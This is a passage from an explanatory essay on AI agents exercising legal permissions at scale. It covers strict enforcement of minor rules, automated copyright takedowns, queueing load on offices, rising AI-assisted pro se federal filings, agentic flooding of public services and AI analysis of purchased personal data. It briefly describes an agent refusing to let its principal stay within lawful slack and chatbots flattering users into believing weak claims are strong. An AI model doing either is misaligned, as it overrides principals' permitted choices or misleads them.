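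The same agent can show both distortions. It may report the café opposite at 9:01 and refuse to let its principal stay out until 9:05. Both actions fall within the entitlement boundary. If every café used such an agent, nine o'clock would become the real closing time, although the council may have chosen nine because it wanted the street clear by ten.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

A developer who accepts this strictness still has to work out what the letter of a law requires. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how hard that is with one of the simplest laws, a speed limit. As Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes, they gave third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, driving data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed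 limits for the route. The students had two weeks to write programs that detected violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

The 52 programmers worked separately on the same hour-long commute. *Strict-ish liability*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students in the letter-of-the-law group found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers traced the variation to the assumptions the students had to make, such as whether to punish every excess or tolerate small ones.

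The least obvious of these assumptions was about how to count offences. An officer with a speed gun measures a car once, so there is no need to decide how many offences ten minutes of speeding amounts to, but a sensor in the car measures continuously. Suppose it takes a reading every second, and the driver is slightly over the limit for ten minutes in total, in eight separate stretches. A program that counts every reading issues 600 tickets, one that counts each stretch issues eight, and one that allows a margin of ten miles per hour issues none. All three programmers could defend their choice. The driver may not even have been careless, since in the experiment hills also pushed the car over the limit when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed.

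Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Nearly all said no, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exception for herself.

The experiment can't show how a traffic authority would do the job, because the participants were students without legal training who analysed one commute and issued no real fines. A written specification can also settle much of the counting problem, but somebody has to write it. The speed limit left the question open because officers used to answer it at the roadside. According to Robohub, such decisions call for someone with rule-making authority. If legislators don't make them, the developer of an agent will make them for all its users, which weakens the claim that the entitlement boundary merely applies what legislatures have decided.

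### What happened when copyright holders automated their complaints

The best-documented case of private parties automating the pursuit of small breaches is American copyright enforcement in the early 2010s. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online service avoids liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material after the copyright holder sends a notice. The user can contest the removal with a counter notice. When people still sent most notices individually, Zittrain thought it was useful that copyright holders had to complain about each item, because this let them tolerate uses they didn't mind.

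Rights holders then adopted software that searched for infringements and sent the notices. Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield collected more than 108 million takedown requests that companies had submitted to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. Trained reviewers checked a random sample of 1,826 for accuracy, all of which appeared to be automated. In about one request in 25, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. One notice about a song by the singer Usher, for example, listed a copy of the film *House of Usher*. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million such mistakes. About one request in 14 raised a possible fair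 use defence, and 28.4% raised a substantive question of some kind, such as whether the request clearly identified the work.

Some of the 28.4% of requests classed as questionable would probably have proved valid on closer review. On the other hand, reviewers gave the sender the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where the material was already gone and could not be inspected. The sample is also weak evidence about services other than Google, which received 99.4% of the notices, and it excludes YouTube. Google helped fund the research, though Urban and colleagues state that it had no say in the methods and did not review the results.

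Copyright notices sent by people often have problems too, so the figures don't support blaming carelessness on machines alone. In a 2006 study of 876 notices, most of which people had written and checked individually, Urban and Laura Quilter found serious questions about the underlying copyright claim in 31%. In a separate sample of Google Image Search requests, mostly from individuals and small businesses, Urban and colleagues found substantive problems in 70.2%, or 36.8% after they excluded one very prolific sender.

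The number of requests changed far more than the error rate. Applied to the full 2013 set, 28.4% means about 31 million questionable requests in six months, while 31% of the older set is about 270 notices in more than three and a half years. (The comparison is rough, because one notice can contain hundreds of requests and the archive grew in between.) A legal department could handle the older volume of errors by reading its post, but the newer volume was unmanageable, and the services that received the most notices began to process them automatically too. Online services told the researchers that people rarely used counter notices and that the procedure was impractical. Sending a notice had become almost effortless, but a person who wanted to contest a mistake still had to do it by hand. At the conference where the speed-limit researchers presented their paper, Surden concluded that appealing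 against a takedown should be as easy as requesting one.

Software of that generation mostly looked for matching titles and files. An AI agent can read a lease, a building permit or a set of employment records and tell whether somebody has broken a condition in it. Kolt expects that agents could allow "perfect enforcement", in which officials discover and penalise even the most minor infractions. This is a forecast, and there seems to be little public evidence yet on how often agents pursue minor breaches.

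### Would full enforcement be a bad thing?

Zittrain argues against full enforcement, mostly for less serious wrongs. One of his reasons is that it amplifies official mistakes. When a regulator misreads a statute but can compel only a few people to comply, the damage is limited. Authorities once banned *Ulysses* and *Candide*, and later generations could read them because the bans were not fully enforced. Zittrain acknowledges the objection that people should follow good rules and repeal bad ones, and he accepts that nobody would hesitate to prevent every murder.

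In the past, full enforcement also needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse it. Zittrain compares two ways to ban smoking in public places: each café owner asks smokers to stop, or the city installs sensitive smoke detectors wired to a central office. The text of the ban could be identical, but in the first case owners who found it absurd could be slow to enforce it, and the city could learn from their reluctance. Automation removes this check. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of video recorders already in customers' homes, after a jury found that the recorders infringed a patent. A higher court suspended the order, but it was conceivable only because EchoStar could change the recorders remotely, without sending anyone to customers' homes.

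Kolt is concerned that full enforcement could hinder dissent, because civil disobedience requires people to be able to break a law long enough for others to notice. He adds that full enforcement could also obstruct lawful reform, because people who want to challenge a law in court might incur a penalty before a judge hears them.

President Ulysses Grant took nearly the opposite view of reform in his 1869 inaugural address, when he said that nothing gets bad laws repealed as effectively as strict enforcement. A speed limit that produced a ticket for every driver on Van Doren's motorway would probably not last a year, because drivers are a majority and they vote. But a law that mainly burdens an unpopular minority could remain in full force indefinitely, and the minority would lose the partial toleration that lets its members live openly and change other people's minds.

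The best argument for full enforcement is equality. When a law is enforced only sometimes, somebody chooses whom to pursue, and people don't always choose fairly. A police officer can warn one speeding driver and fine the next, whereas a traffic camera, as Zittrain acknowledges, gives no special treatment for race, wealth or gender. Stanford CIS (2010) lists several legal scholars, among them Neil Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng, who favour building compliance into the physical environment because it is less discriminatory or more effective. Becker's figures partly support them. With a £500 fine and 2% detection, one owner in 50 pays £500 and the other 49 pay nothing for doing the same thing. With a £10 fine and full detection, all 50 pay £10 and the council collects the same total.

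Hartzog and colleagues propose a compromise in which a government that automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement and inefficiency at another. For example, a city might use cameras to find every car that runs a red light but require an officer to review each case before anyone gets a fine. The review gives drivers some protection against mechanical mistakes, but it also brings back the discretion that worried the advocates of equality.

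### Private agents and selective strictness

Nearly all of this debate is about the state. The equality argument applies poorly to agents that work for private principals, because a principal decides whom the agent watches. A café owner can have her agent report every breach by the competitor across the road and ignore her friend next door. The competitor then faces full enforcement while the street as a whole doesn't. This is as severe as enforcement by camera and as open to favouritism as enforcement by an officer. The equality argument would support private enforcement by agents only if they covered everyone and the council lowered the fine.

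An agent can still be right to pursue small breaches. Suppose an employer regularly fails to pay staff for the fifteen minutes they spend closing up, and few complain because the sum is small and the employer is their boss. The law is underenforced here too, but the employer has no more right to the money saved than the company in the complaints scheme had. An agent that recovers the pay for every quarter of an hour gets the worker what she earned, whereas the rival café owner who reports late tables may have lost only a competitive advantage.

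Before an agent pursues a minor breach, it is worth checking whether the breach wronged its principal or only broke a public rule, and whether the penalty would make sense if every offender paid it. An order to hand over unpaid wages clearly would, but a £500 fine for leaving tables out an hour late would not. The size of that fine is fairly good evidence that the council never expected to collect it every night.

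## How to estimate the load when every permitted filing is made

A council that sets a £500 fine and expects to collect it rarely is relying on a volume that no rule fixes, as is a complaints service that hires only enough staff for one in a hundred of the complaints people could make. To estimate what happens when agents raise that volume, one needs to know how many filings the law permits, how many people make now, how long each takes to handle, and how much spare capacity the office has. An office can often work out the number of permitted filings easily by counting customers, tenants or planning applications, but it has had little reason to do so if it has only ever received a small fraction of them.

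### More of the same, or a different problem

Lawyers often talk about "scale" without defining it. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. When "scale is more", increasing an activity increases the effects it already has, though not always in proportion. For example, a thousand privacy violations are worse than one because there are more of them. When "scale is different", enough of the activity produces new kinds of effects. In the paper's vaccination example, if too few people are vaccinated to reach herd immunity, more people catch the existing disease, but the virus also has more chances to mutate into strains that infect vaccinated people.

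They describe four ways in which scale can change a problem, and lawful filings could show all of them.

Using a permission at scale can affect people whom a single use would not. One person's browsing history mostly concerns that person, but a company with millions of histories can draw conclusions about people who never gave it any data. A large volume of filings affects others waiting in the same queue, who may never have used an agent.

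Large numbers can also create new problems. A few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but a great many would change what it is like to walk there. Thousands of agents running on the same model could misread a rule in the same way and send an office thousands of filings with the same mistake in a week, which thousands of people working separately would be unlikely to do.

Scale can also undermine an assumption behind a rule. A rule that makes information public may assume that nobody has the time to compile it, as with the paper court files Surden discussed, but software can. Remedies that work for a handful of cases may stop working when there are many, as Solove argued about individual data rights.

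McKenna and Hartzog are strict about what counts as a difference in kind. A harm may grow enough to justify a new law and still be the same kind of harm. They also point out that scale sometimes reduces the need for law. Quiet electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, but if nearly every car were electric, people would stop relying on their ears.

### Why a nearly full office fails suddenly

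Extra filings might seem a clear case of "more", since each one takes an official a little more time. Whether that is right depends on how busy the office already is. The simplest formula from the mathematics of queues shows why:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here "average time" is the mean time from a case's arrival to its completion, and capacity is the number of cases the office can finish in a day if it never runs out of work. Suppose capacity is 100 cases a day.

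| Cases arriving per day | Average time per case | Cases in the office at any moment, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| More than 100 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

If an office can handle 100 cases a day, going from 80 to 95 adds 19% to its work and makes the wait four times as long. Going from 95 to 99 adds another 4% and makes the wait five times longer again. Waits grow this fast because cases arrive unevenly. An office with slack clears a busy day's leftovers on the next quiet day, but at 99 cases a day it has almost no quiet days. At 110, it falls behind by ten cases a day and has a backlog of 2,500 after 250 working days.

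Longer cases have the same effect as more cases. If each one takes 25% longer to read, the office can finish only 80 a day, so the 80 that arrive are already too many.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time each one needs varies at random, and that the office handles them one at a time. It also assumes that nobody gives up and that staff never rush. In a real office, people would give up and staff would rush long before the backlog became infinite. The formula is therefore better for estimating the load at which problems begin than for predicting what those problems will be. They may include a long queue, careless decisions, or people with good claims who give up on filing them.

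It also shows that an extra filing mostly delays other people. At 95 cases a day, one more arrival each day raises the average time from 0.2 to 0.25 days. The person who files the extra case waits 0.25 days. The other 95 people wait an additional 0.05 days each, or 4.75 days in total, which is nineteen times as long. An agent that considers only its principal's wait would account for about a twentieth of the delay it causes. Here the number of filings becomes a different problem in McKenna and Hartzog's sense, because the extra filing harms people who had no part in it.

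The energy complaints service's 40 caseworkers could close exactly as many complaints as arrived. Each year, households had 1,980,000 lawful grounds for complaint that they didn't use. If agents referred 5% of them, the service would receive 99,000 extra complaints a year, which would take its caseworkers nearly five years to close.

### Self-represented plaintiffs in American federal courts

The best evidence on whether AI has increased lawful filings comes from the United States federal courts, where people may bring a civil case without a lawyer, as self-represented or "pro se" litigants. Filing this way has never been easy. The fee is $405, and the complaint must explain why a federal court has jurisdiction and give enough facts to make the claim plausible.

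In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. Until 2022, about 11% of new cases each year involved a self-represented litigant. The share was 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases had averaged 23,210 a year and reached 41,490 in 2025. They made up 59% of the growth in civil filings.

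Nearly all the additional litigants were plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. One would expect more plaintiffs when suing gets easier, because people can choose whether to sue but have to respond somehow when they are sued.

Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI tools were available. The self-represented share rose sharply where self-representation was already common, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases, and barely changed where it was rare, as in patent and product liability cases. This is roughly what we would expect if AI makes it easier to write a complaint but helps less with months of evidence and expert testimony. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in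 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Shah and Levy measured how much work these cases created by counting entries in court dockets, which list everything the parties and the judge file in a case. They matched 46 million entries to cases in the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish full data. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than they had before AI tools spread. The average self-represented case had 38% more entries (23.3, up from 16.9), which implies that there were about 87% more of these cases. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

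A docket entry can be a forty-page motion or a one-line notice of a hearing, so 158% more entries does not mean 158% more work. The courts also haven't visibly slowed down, since about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Either judges still had slack, or they spent less time on each filing, or many of the new entries needed little attention. Shah and Levy can't yet tell which. So far, the federal courts' existing problem seems to have grown, but the sudden rise in waiting times that the queue formula predicts near full capacity hasn't appeared.

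The mix of outcomes also changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Shah and Levy considered whether easier filing might attract weaker cases, as it did in the invented complaints scheme, but found little sign of it.

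### One permission fills up in Vermont

The federal district court in Vermont used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year. In fiscal year 2024 it received 1,121. Almost all the additional cases came from people who had applied for green cards or other immigration benefits and had heard nothing, some for two years or more. They asked the court to make the immigration agency decide by issuing a writ of mandamus, which orders an agency to perform a duty it owes someone.

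From 2023, members of online groups for immigration applicants shared instructions for using AI to help them file lawsuits in Vermont, where the court was small and quick. They did not need to live there, because the rules on where to sue the agency's director were permissive. In one widely circulated post, the writer described asking Microsoft Copilot for a draft and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to improve it.

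Shah and Levy regard these cases as legitimate, each with a real application and a real grievance. Under the entitlement boundary, an agent would have no reason to refuse any of them. Yet a court that had handled 45 such litigants a year then had 25 times as many, because strangers had pooled what they knew about the easiest place to file. It is impossible to tell from the count of 1,121 cases alone whether applicants overwhelmed a small court or finally had a practical way to make an agency do its job, and quite possibly both are true.

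Vermont had almost no effect on the national figures. Without it, the rise in self-represented cases looks nearly the same.

### What the complaints themselves show

A rise in filings after 2022 doesn't prove that the new plaintiffs used AI. Shah and Levy therefore took a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

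Lawyers wrote many of these complaints. The sample comes from a public archive where mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, so it probably includes too few complaints from self-represented litigants. The sample is good evidence that AI writing has spread through federal complaints in general, but it does not connect that writing to the extra plaintiffs.

Shah and Levy acknowledge a larger gap, which is that they have no comparison group without AI. Everyone gained access to the same tools at the same time, so they can compare only with the past. They call their study descriptive and do not claim to have measured how many cases AI caused. They argue that the sharp rise in a series that had been stable for about twenty years is hard to explain if AI played no part.

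*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) comes closer to measuring the extra plaintiffs. Across about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025, self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. The match with Shah and Levy's 16.8% is partly a coincidence, because their figure covers only 2025 and includes defendants. Both studies also use the same federal records, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation.

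Cohen-Sasson reports that the share had been almost flat until ChatGPT appeared, then began to rise by about three percentage points a year, with no significant initial jump. It reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. A slow acceleration fits AI better than a sudden step would, because people learn about a new tool gradually.

The study then examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It scored each complaint for three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain overused words, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before 2022 also scored highly, because some people write like that, so Cohen-Sasson measured the increase over the pre-2022 rate. Among complaints not written on a court form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

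| Freely written complaints after November 2022 | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Over before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

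The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of them. That is too few to compare win rates, but the difference in dismissals is statistically significant. Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations, though the study can't separate them. Federal judges look for specific facts, while language models are better at producing fluent paragraphs with citations. Easier drafting may bring in cases that were not worth a week's work before. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which may persuade some people that a weak case is a good one.

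Timing may explain part of the gap. The flagged share rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so flagged complaints are newer on average. A new case is among the finished ones only if it ended quickly, and judges dismiss most self-represented cases that end quickly. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open, and the gap could shrink as they finish.

If it holds, it is consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that overall outcomes changed little, because only a minority of complaints are flagged. It would also somewhat support the worry that easier filing brings in weaker claims, though the effect is much smaller than in the complaints scheme.

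### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes most of Shah and Levy's account, and its main alternative explanation is economic. Self-represented filings started to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households got deeper into debt and found lawyers harder to afford. The types of case Shah and Levy call simple, such as consumer credit and foreclosure, are also the ones that affect poorer people, whereas patent holders can usually pay for a lawyer. The response adds that Shah and Levy's data show the self-represented share rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. If so, the share was less stable before AI than they suggest.

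Debt does not explain the pattern very well, though. People who fall behind on debts mostly end up in court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If hardship were driving people to court, that share would probably have risen.

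Politics is a stronger alternative explanation for the 2025 increase. By October 2025, the federal consumer finance agency had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new cases. People who might have relied on these agencies may have filed their own suits instead. This could explain part of the largest annual jump, particularly in civil rights cases, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration.

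Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, for good general reasons. Some of them wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and they often miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The published benchmark for Pangram did not cover legal documents. But Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints are legal documents, and the detector raised only one false alarm among them. AI text that it missed would make the true share higher than 18%. (The response also describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented litigants, which is wrong.)

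The response's objection to the word "burden" is stronger. Shah and Levy treat every additional docket entry as a load on the court, yet their figures show self-represented litigants losing slightly less often and settling slightly more. Courts exist to spend time on valid claims, which is the access-to-justice argument in another setting. The response also points out that cases with lawyers have increased too, and that companies may use AI to sue debtors in bulk. Ten thousand lawsuits from a debt collector would lengthen the queue as much as the same number of complaints from individuals.

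So a good part of the critique still holds, including the point that nobody has measured AI's share of the rise. Shah and Levy concede this, as does Cohen-Sasson. Someone estimating the load on another institution can reasonably use a doubling of self-represented plaintiffs in about three years as a guide to what may happen after chatbots become common, but not as a measured effect of AI.

### Surges in other public services

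Courts keep unusually good records. The evidence for other services is broader but less detailed, and most of it is in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). The paper defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service.

Their causal model starts from the reasoning behind ordeals, that people apply only if the benefit is worth the trouble. AI makes it easier to learn the rules, deal with the forms and put up with the unpleasantness of bureaucracy. It can also increase the benefit, for example by making an application more complete or an objection more persuasive. More people then make requests, or the same people make longer ones. Even an app can increase requests. When Boston introduced one for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33%.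 The service comes under strain if its budget assumed that most people would not ask. Some budgets do this openly, such as that of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which bases its forecasts of benefit spending on how many people have claimed in the past.

Companies also have a financial incentive to increase demand. Claims management firms already file flight-delay and injury claims in bulk and keep part of the money, and AI lowers their cost per claim. Their suggestions may lead people to file claims they would never have thought of making.

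To find out whether this is happening, Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to public consultations. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services. They counted a service only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source attributed the change to AI. Only 84 met all three conditions, and government officials made the attribution in 58 of those.

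Requests became longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, and both happened in 42. By the queue formula, longer requests can use up an office's spare capacity just as extra requests can.

Some of the recent examples are striking:

- Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and attributed it largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win.
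- The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests in 2025, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.
- In Britain, consultations on local plans, which guide where building may take place, attracted more comments and longer ones. Authorities have started to use AI tools to analyse them.
- During consultations on Japan's energy strategy, the authorities blocked some submissions by internet address and dismissed others in batches.

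The Japanese example shows how a flood of comments can harm someone who took no part in it. A resident who spent an evening on a thoughtful comment may go unheard if officials discard it along with a batch of similar ones. McKenna and Hartzog would probably call this a different problem, because the extra comments have made an existing comment less likely to be read.

Most of the strain so far has been moderate. The more serious cases involve courts and, in the Netherlands, objections to property valuations for tax. In these cases, a successful claim is worth money or the law obliges officials to process every submission, and the difficulty of filing had been the main limit on the number of filings. Schmitz and colleagues expect tax returns and other court claims to be exposed for the same reasons. Officials can check for these features before a surge begins, without forecasting what AI will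 be able to do.

The 84 cases are useful as a list of places to look, but they can't show how common flooding is. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services where someone had blamed a surge on AI, and one member of the team decided which to include, with help from language models. Only 25 cases have figures covering several years, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. This argument has some force, but officials who read the same news stories about AI are not fully independent, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog.

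### People with AI help, and agents acting alone

Schmitz and colleagues count even an ordinary chatbot with web search as an agent. In almost all their cases, a person asked a language model for text and then submitted it by hand. They found no sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. The court studies also describe people with a grievance who probably had help writing it down.

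A person using a chatbot gains skill and saves time, but attention and fatigue still limit how often she files, as in the earlier planning example. Evidence about chatbots is therefore of little help in predicting what will happen when an agent removes those limits too.

A hypothetical district illustrates the difference. It handles 400 planning applications a year, each application attracts two objections on average, and a planning officer takes five minutes to read an objection. In the first scenario, AI help doubles the number of objections, much as the number of self-represented plaintiffs doubled in the federal courts. In the second, 1,000 residents each tell an agent to watch every application and object wherever it can.

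| | Objections per year | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 800 | 67 |
| AI help doubles the number | 1,600 | 133 |
| 1,000 agents object to one application in ten | 40,000 | 3,333 |
| 1,000 agents object to every application | 400,000 | 33,333 |

The council could probably absorb another 67 hours. The workload in the last row would take about twenty officers reading objections full-time. That is an extreme case, since many applications give no valid ground for objecting, and few residents would want their name on 400 objections to their neighbours' plans. Officers could also group objections that make the same point. But even if agents found a valid ground in only one application in ten, the reading would take fifty times as long as it does today.

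Filing records can help show whether AI is helping people write or agents are acting alone. The number of people who file should rise in the first case, while the number of filings per person should rise much faster in the second. The federal courts look like the first case. Most AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in Cohen-Sasson's sample before, and a preliminary analysis by Shah and Levy, which relies on surnames, suggests that only a small part of the increase comes from existing litigants filing more often.

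Many offices will find this hard to check, because the two patterns look identical if they record only the total number of submissions. Schmitz and colleagues add that officials mostly notice AI by its writing style, which doesn't help when people file through a short tick-box form.

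## A case to judge: buying and combining personal data for mass surveillance

Staff at a court or planning office notice when agents flood them with filings, but when a government agency starts to use a permission at scale, the people affected may never find out. American agencies are allowed to buy many kinds of records about people without a warrant, and those people usually can't tell. In 2026, the question of whether AI may analyse such records in bulk helped bring Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, into court against the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense adopted in September 2025).

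### What agencies may buy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. In two 1970s cases, one about a man's bank records and the other about the phone numbers a man had dialled, the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover information people had given to a business. The Court reasoned that by sharing the information, they took the risk that the business would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

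Congress added some protection in 1986 with a law that stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, but the law lets them sell many of the same records to others. It also doesn't cover data brokers, which collect records from phone apps, advertisers, shops and public registers and sell them. An agency that can't simply ask a phone company where someone has been can often buy similar data from a broker.

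One of these records reveals little on its own. It might show that a phone was near a pharmacy at 4:10, and identify the phone by an advertising ID instead of its owner's name. But if many records place the same phone at one house at night and at one office during working hours, an analyst can usually work out who owns it, and then look up where else it has been.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought location data of this kind and did not believe it needed a warrant. It also said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American records.

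This permission was weak at first, because Congress did not foresee a market in phone locations when it wrote the 1986 law. It is harder to classify now, because legislators have considered the practice but Congress has never decided to allow it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

### What AI changes

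Ordinary software has joined databases for decades. It works best when two records share a phone number or an address, and it is poor at judging what a sentence means. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who are not lawyers but consulted an expert in national security law, describes the difference. An agency could always search a large collection of messages for a dissident's name, and a careful dissident could avoid using it. An AI system can read every message for its meaning. (Phone companies may not sell the contents of private messages, so for bought data the example fits public posts and comments better.)

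To use invented figures, suppose an agency buys records about the 10 million residents of a large urban area, and an analyst needs eight hours to turn one resident's records into a readable profile. At $50 an hour, each profile costs $400. Profiling everybody would cost $4 billion and occupy 50,000 analysts for a year, so the agency profiles only people it already suspects. If an AI system can produce each profile for ten cents, profiling everybody costs $1 million, and the agency can afford to include residents it has no reason to suspect.

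The system would also make mistakes about people whom no analyst would have looked at. An error rate that would be tolerable for a list of suspects becomes a serious problem when the system screens every resident. Suppose 1,000 of the residents are a real threat, and the system classifies 99% of people correctly. It flags 990 of the 1,000, but also about 100,000 harmless residents, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat.

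### How courts have treated lost effort

American courts have recognised for decades that the effort needed to gather information can protect privacy. In the 1989 Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman whose company they were investigating. The FBI had compiled such records on millions of people, mostly from arrests and convictions that local courts and police had already made public. The journalists argued that nobody could have a privacy interest in public facts.

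The Court disagreed. It saw a large difference between records scattered across the country, which a person might find after a diligent search, and a single computerised summary. It called the protection that came from this scattering "practical obscurity". The case concerned an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act rather than the Constitution, and it limited what the government had to release without limiting what it could gather. But the justices accepted that compiling harmless public records can itself invade privacy.

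The same idea appeared in a Fourth Amendment case, *United States v. Jones* (2012). Investigators had attached a GPS device to the car of a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, and tracked the car for 28 days without a valid warrant. The majority held that this was a search because the investigators had physically trespassed on his car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the trespass was irrelevant. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching one car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, and few investigations could have justified it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar point about limited police budgets in a separate opinion. Five years earlier, Surden had described protections of this kind as latent structural constraints.

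In a 2014 essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated how much it would cost police per hour to track one suspect's location.

| Method | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Five officers following secretly in cars | $275 |
| A radio beeper on the car, with officers following its signal | About $110 |
| A GPS device used for one day | $10 |
| A GPS device used for 28 days | $0.36 |
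| Location data from a phone company for 28 days | $0.04 to $4.17, depending on the company |

The beeper, which the Supreme Court in 1983 allowed police to use on public roads, made the job about two and a half times cheaper. A GPS device used for 28 days made it more than 700 times cheaper. Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb, that courts treat the use of a new method as a search if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule is crude, since price doesn't measure how intimate the information is, but it gives judges a number to use. It was also about tracking one person, whereas in the urban example above, the cost per person falls by a factor of 4,000 and the agency no longer has to choose whom to watch.

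In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Court adopted much of Alito's reasoning. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search even though a phone company held them. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that such tracking had become cheap and easy, and that it covered everyone with a phone, so police could look back at the movements of people they had not suspected at the time.

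The Court went further on 29 June 2026. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police looking for a man who had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 used a "geofence" warrant to make Google supply data about phones near the building around the time of the robbery. The Court held that this, too, was a search, although it covered only two hours (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six justices that people do not surrender their location to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Alito dissented. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

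The legal scholar Orin Kerr had already described the pattern behind many such rulings in a 2011 *Harvard Law Review* article. Under his theory, called equilibrium-adjustment, judges try to restore roughly the old balance between police and public by strengthening Fourth Amendment protection when a new technology makes it much easier for the government to gather evidence, and weakening it when technology helps criminals. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained contraband, because a suspect could drive the evidence away while an officer went to find a judge.

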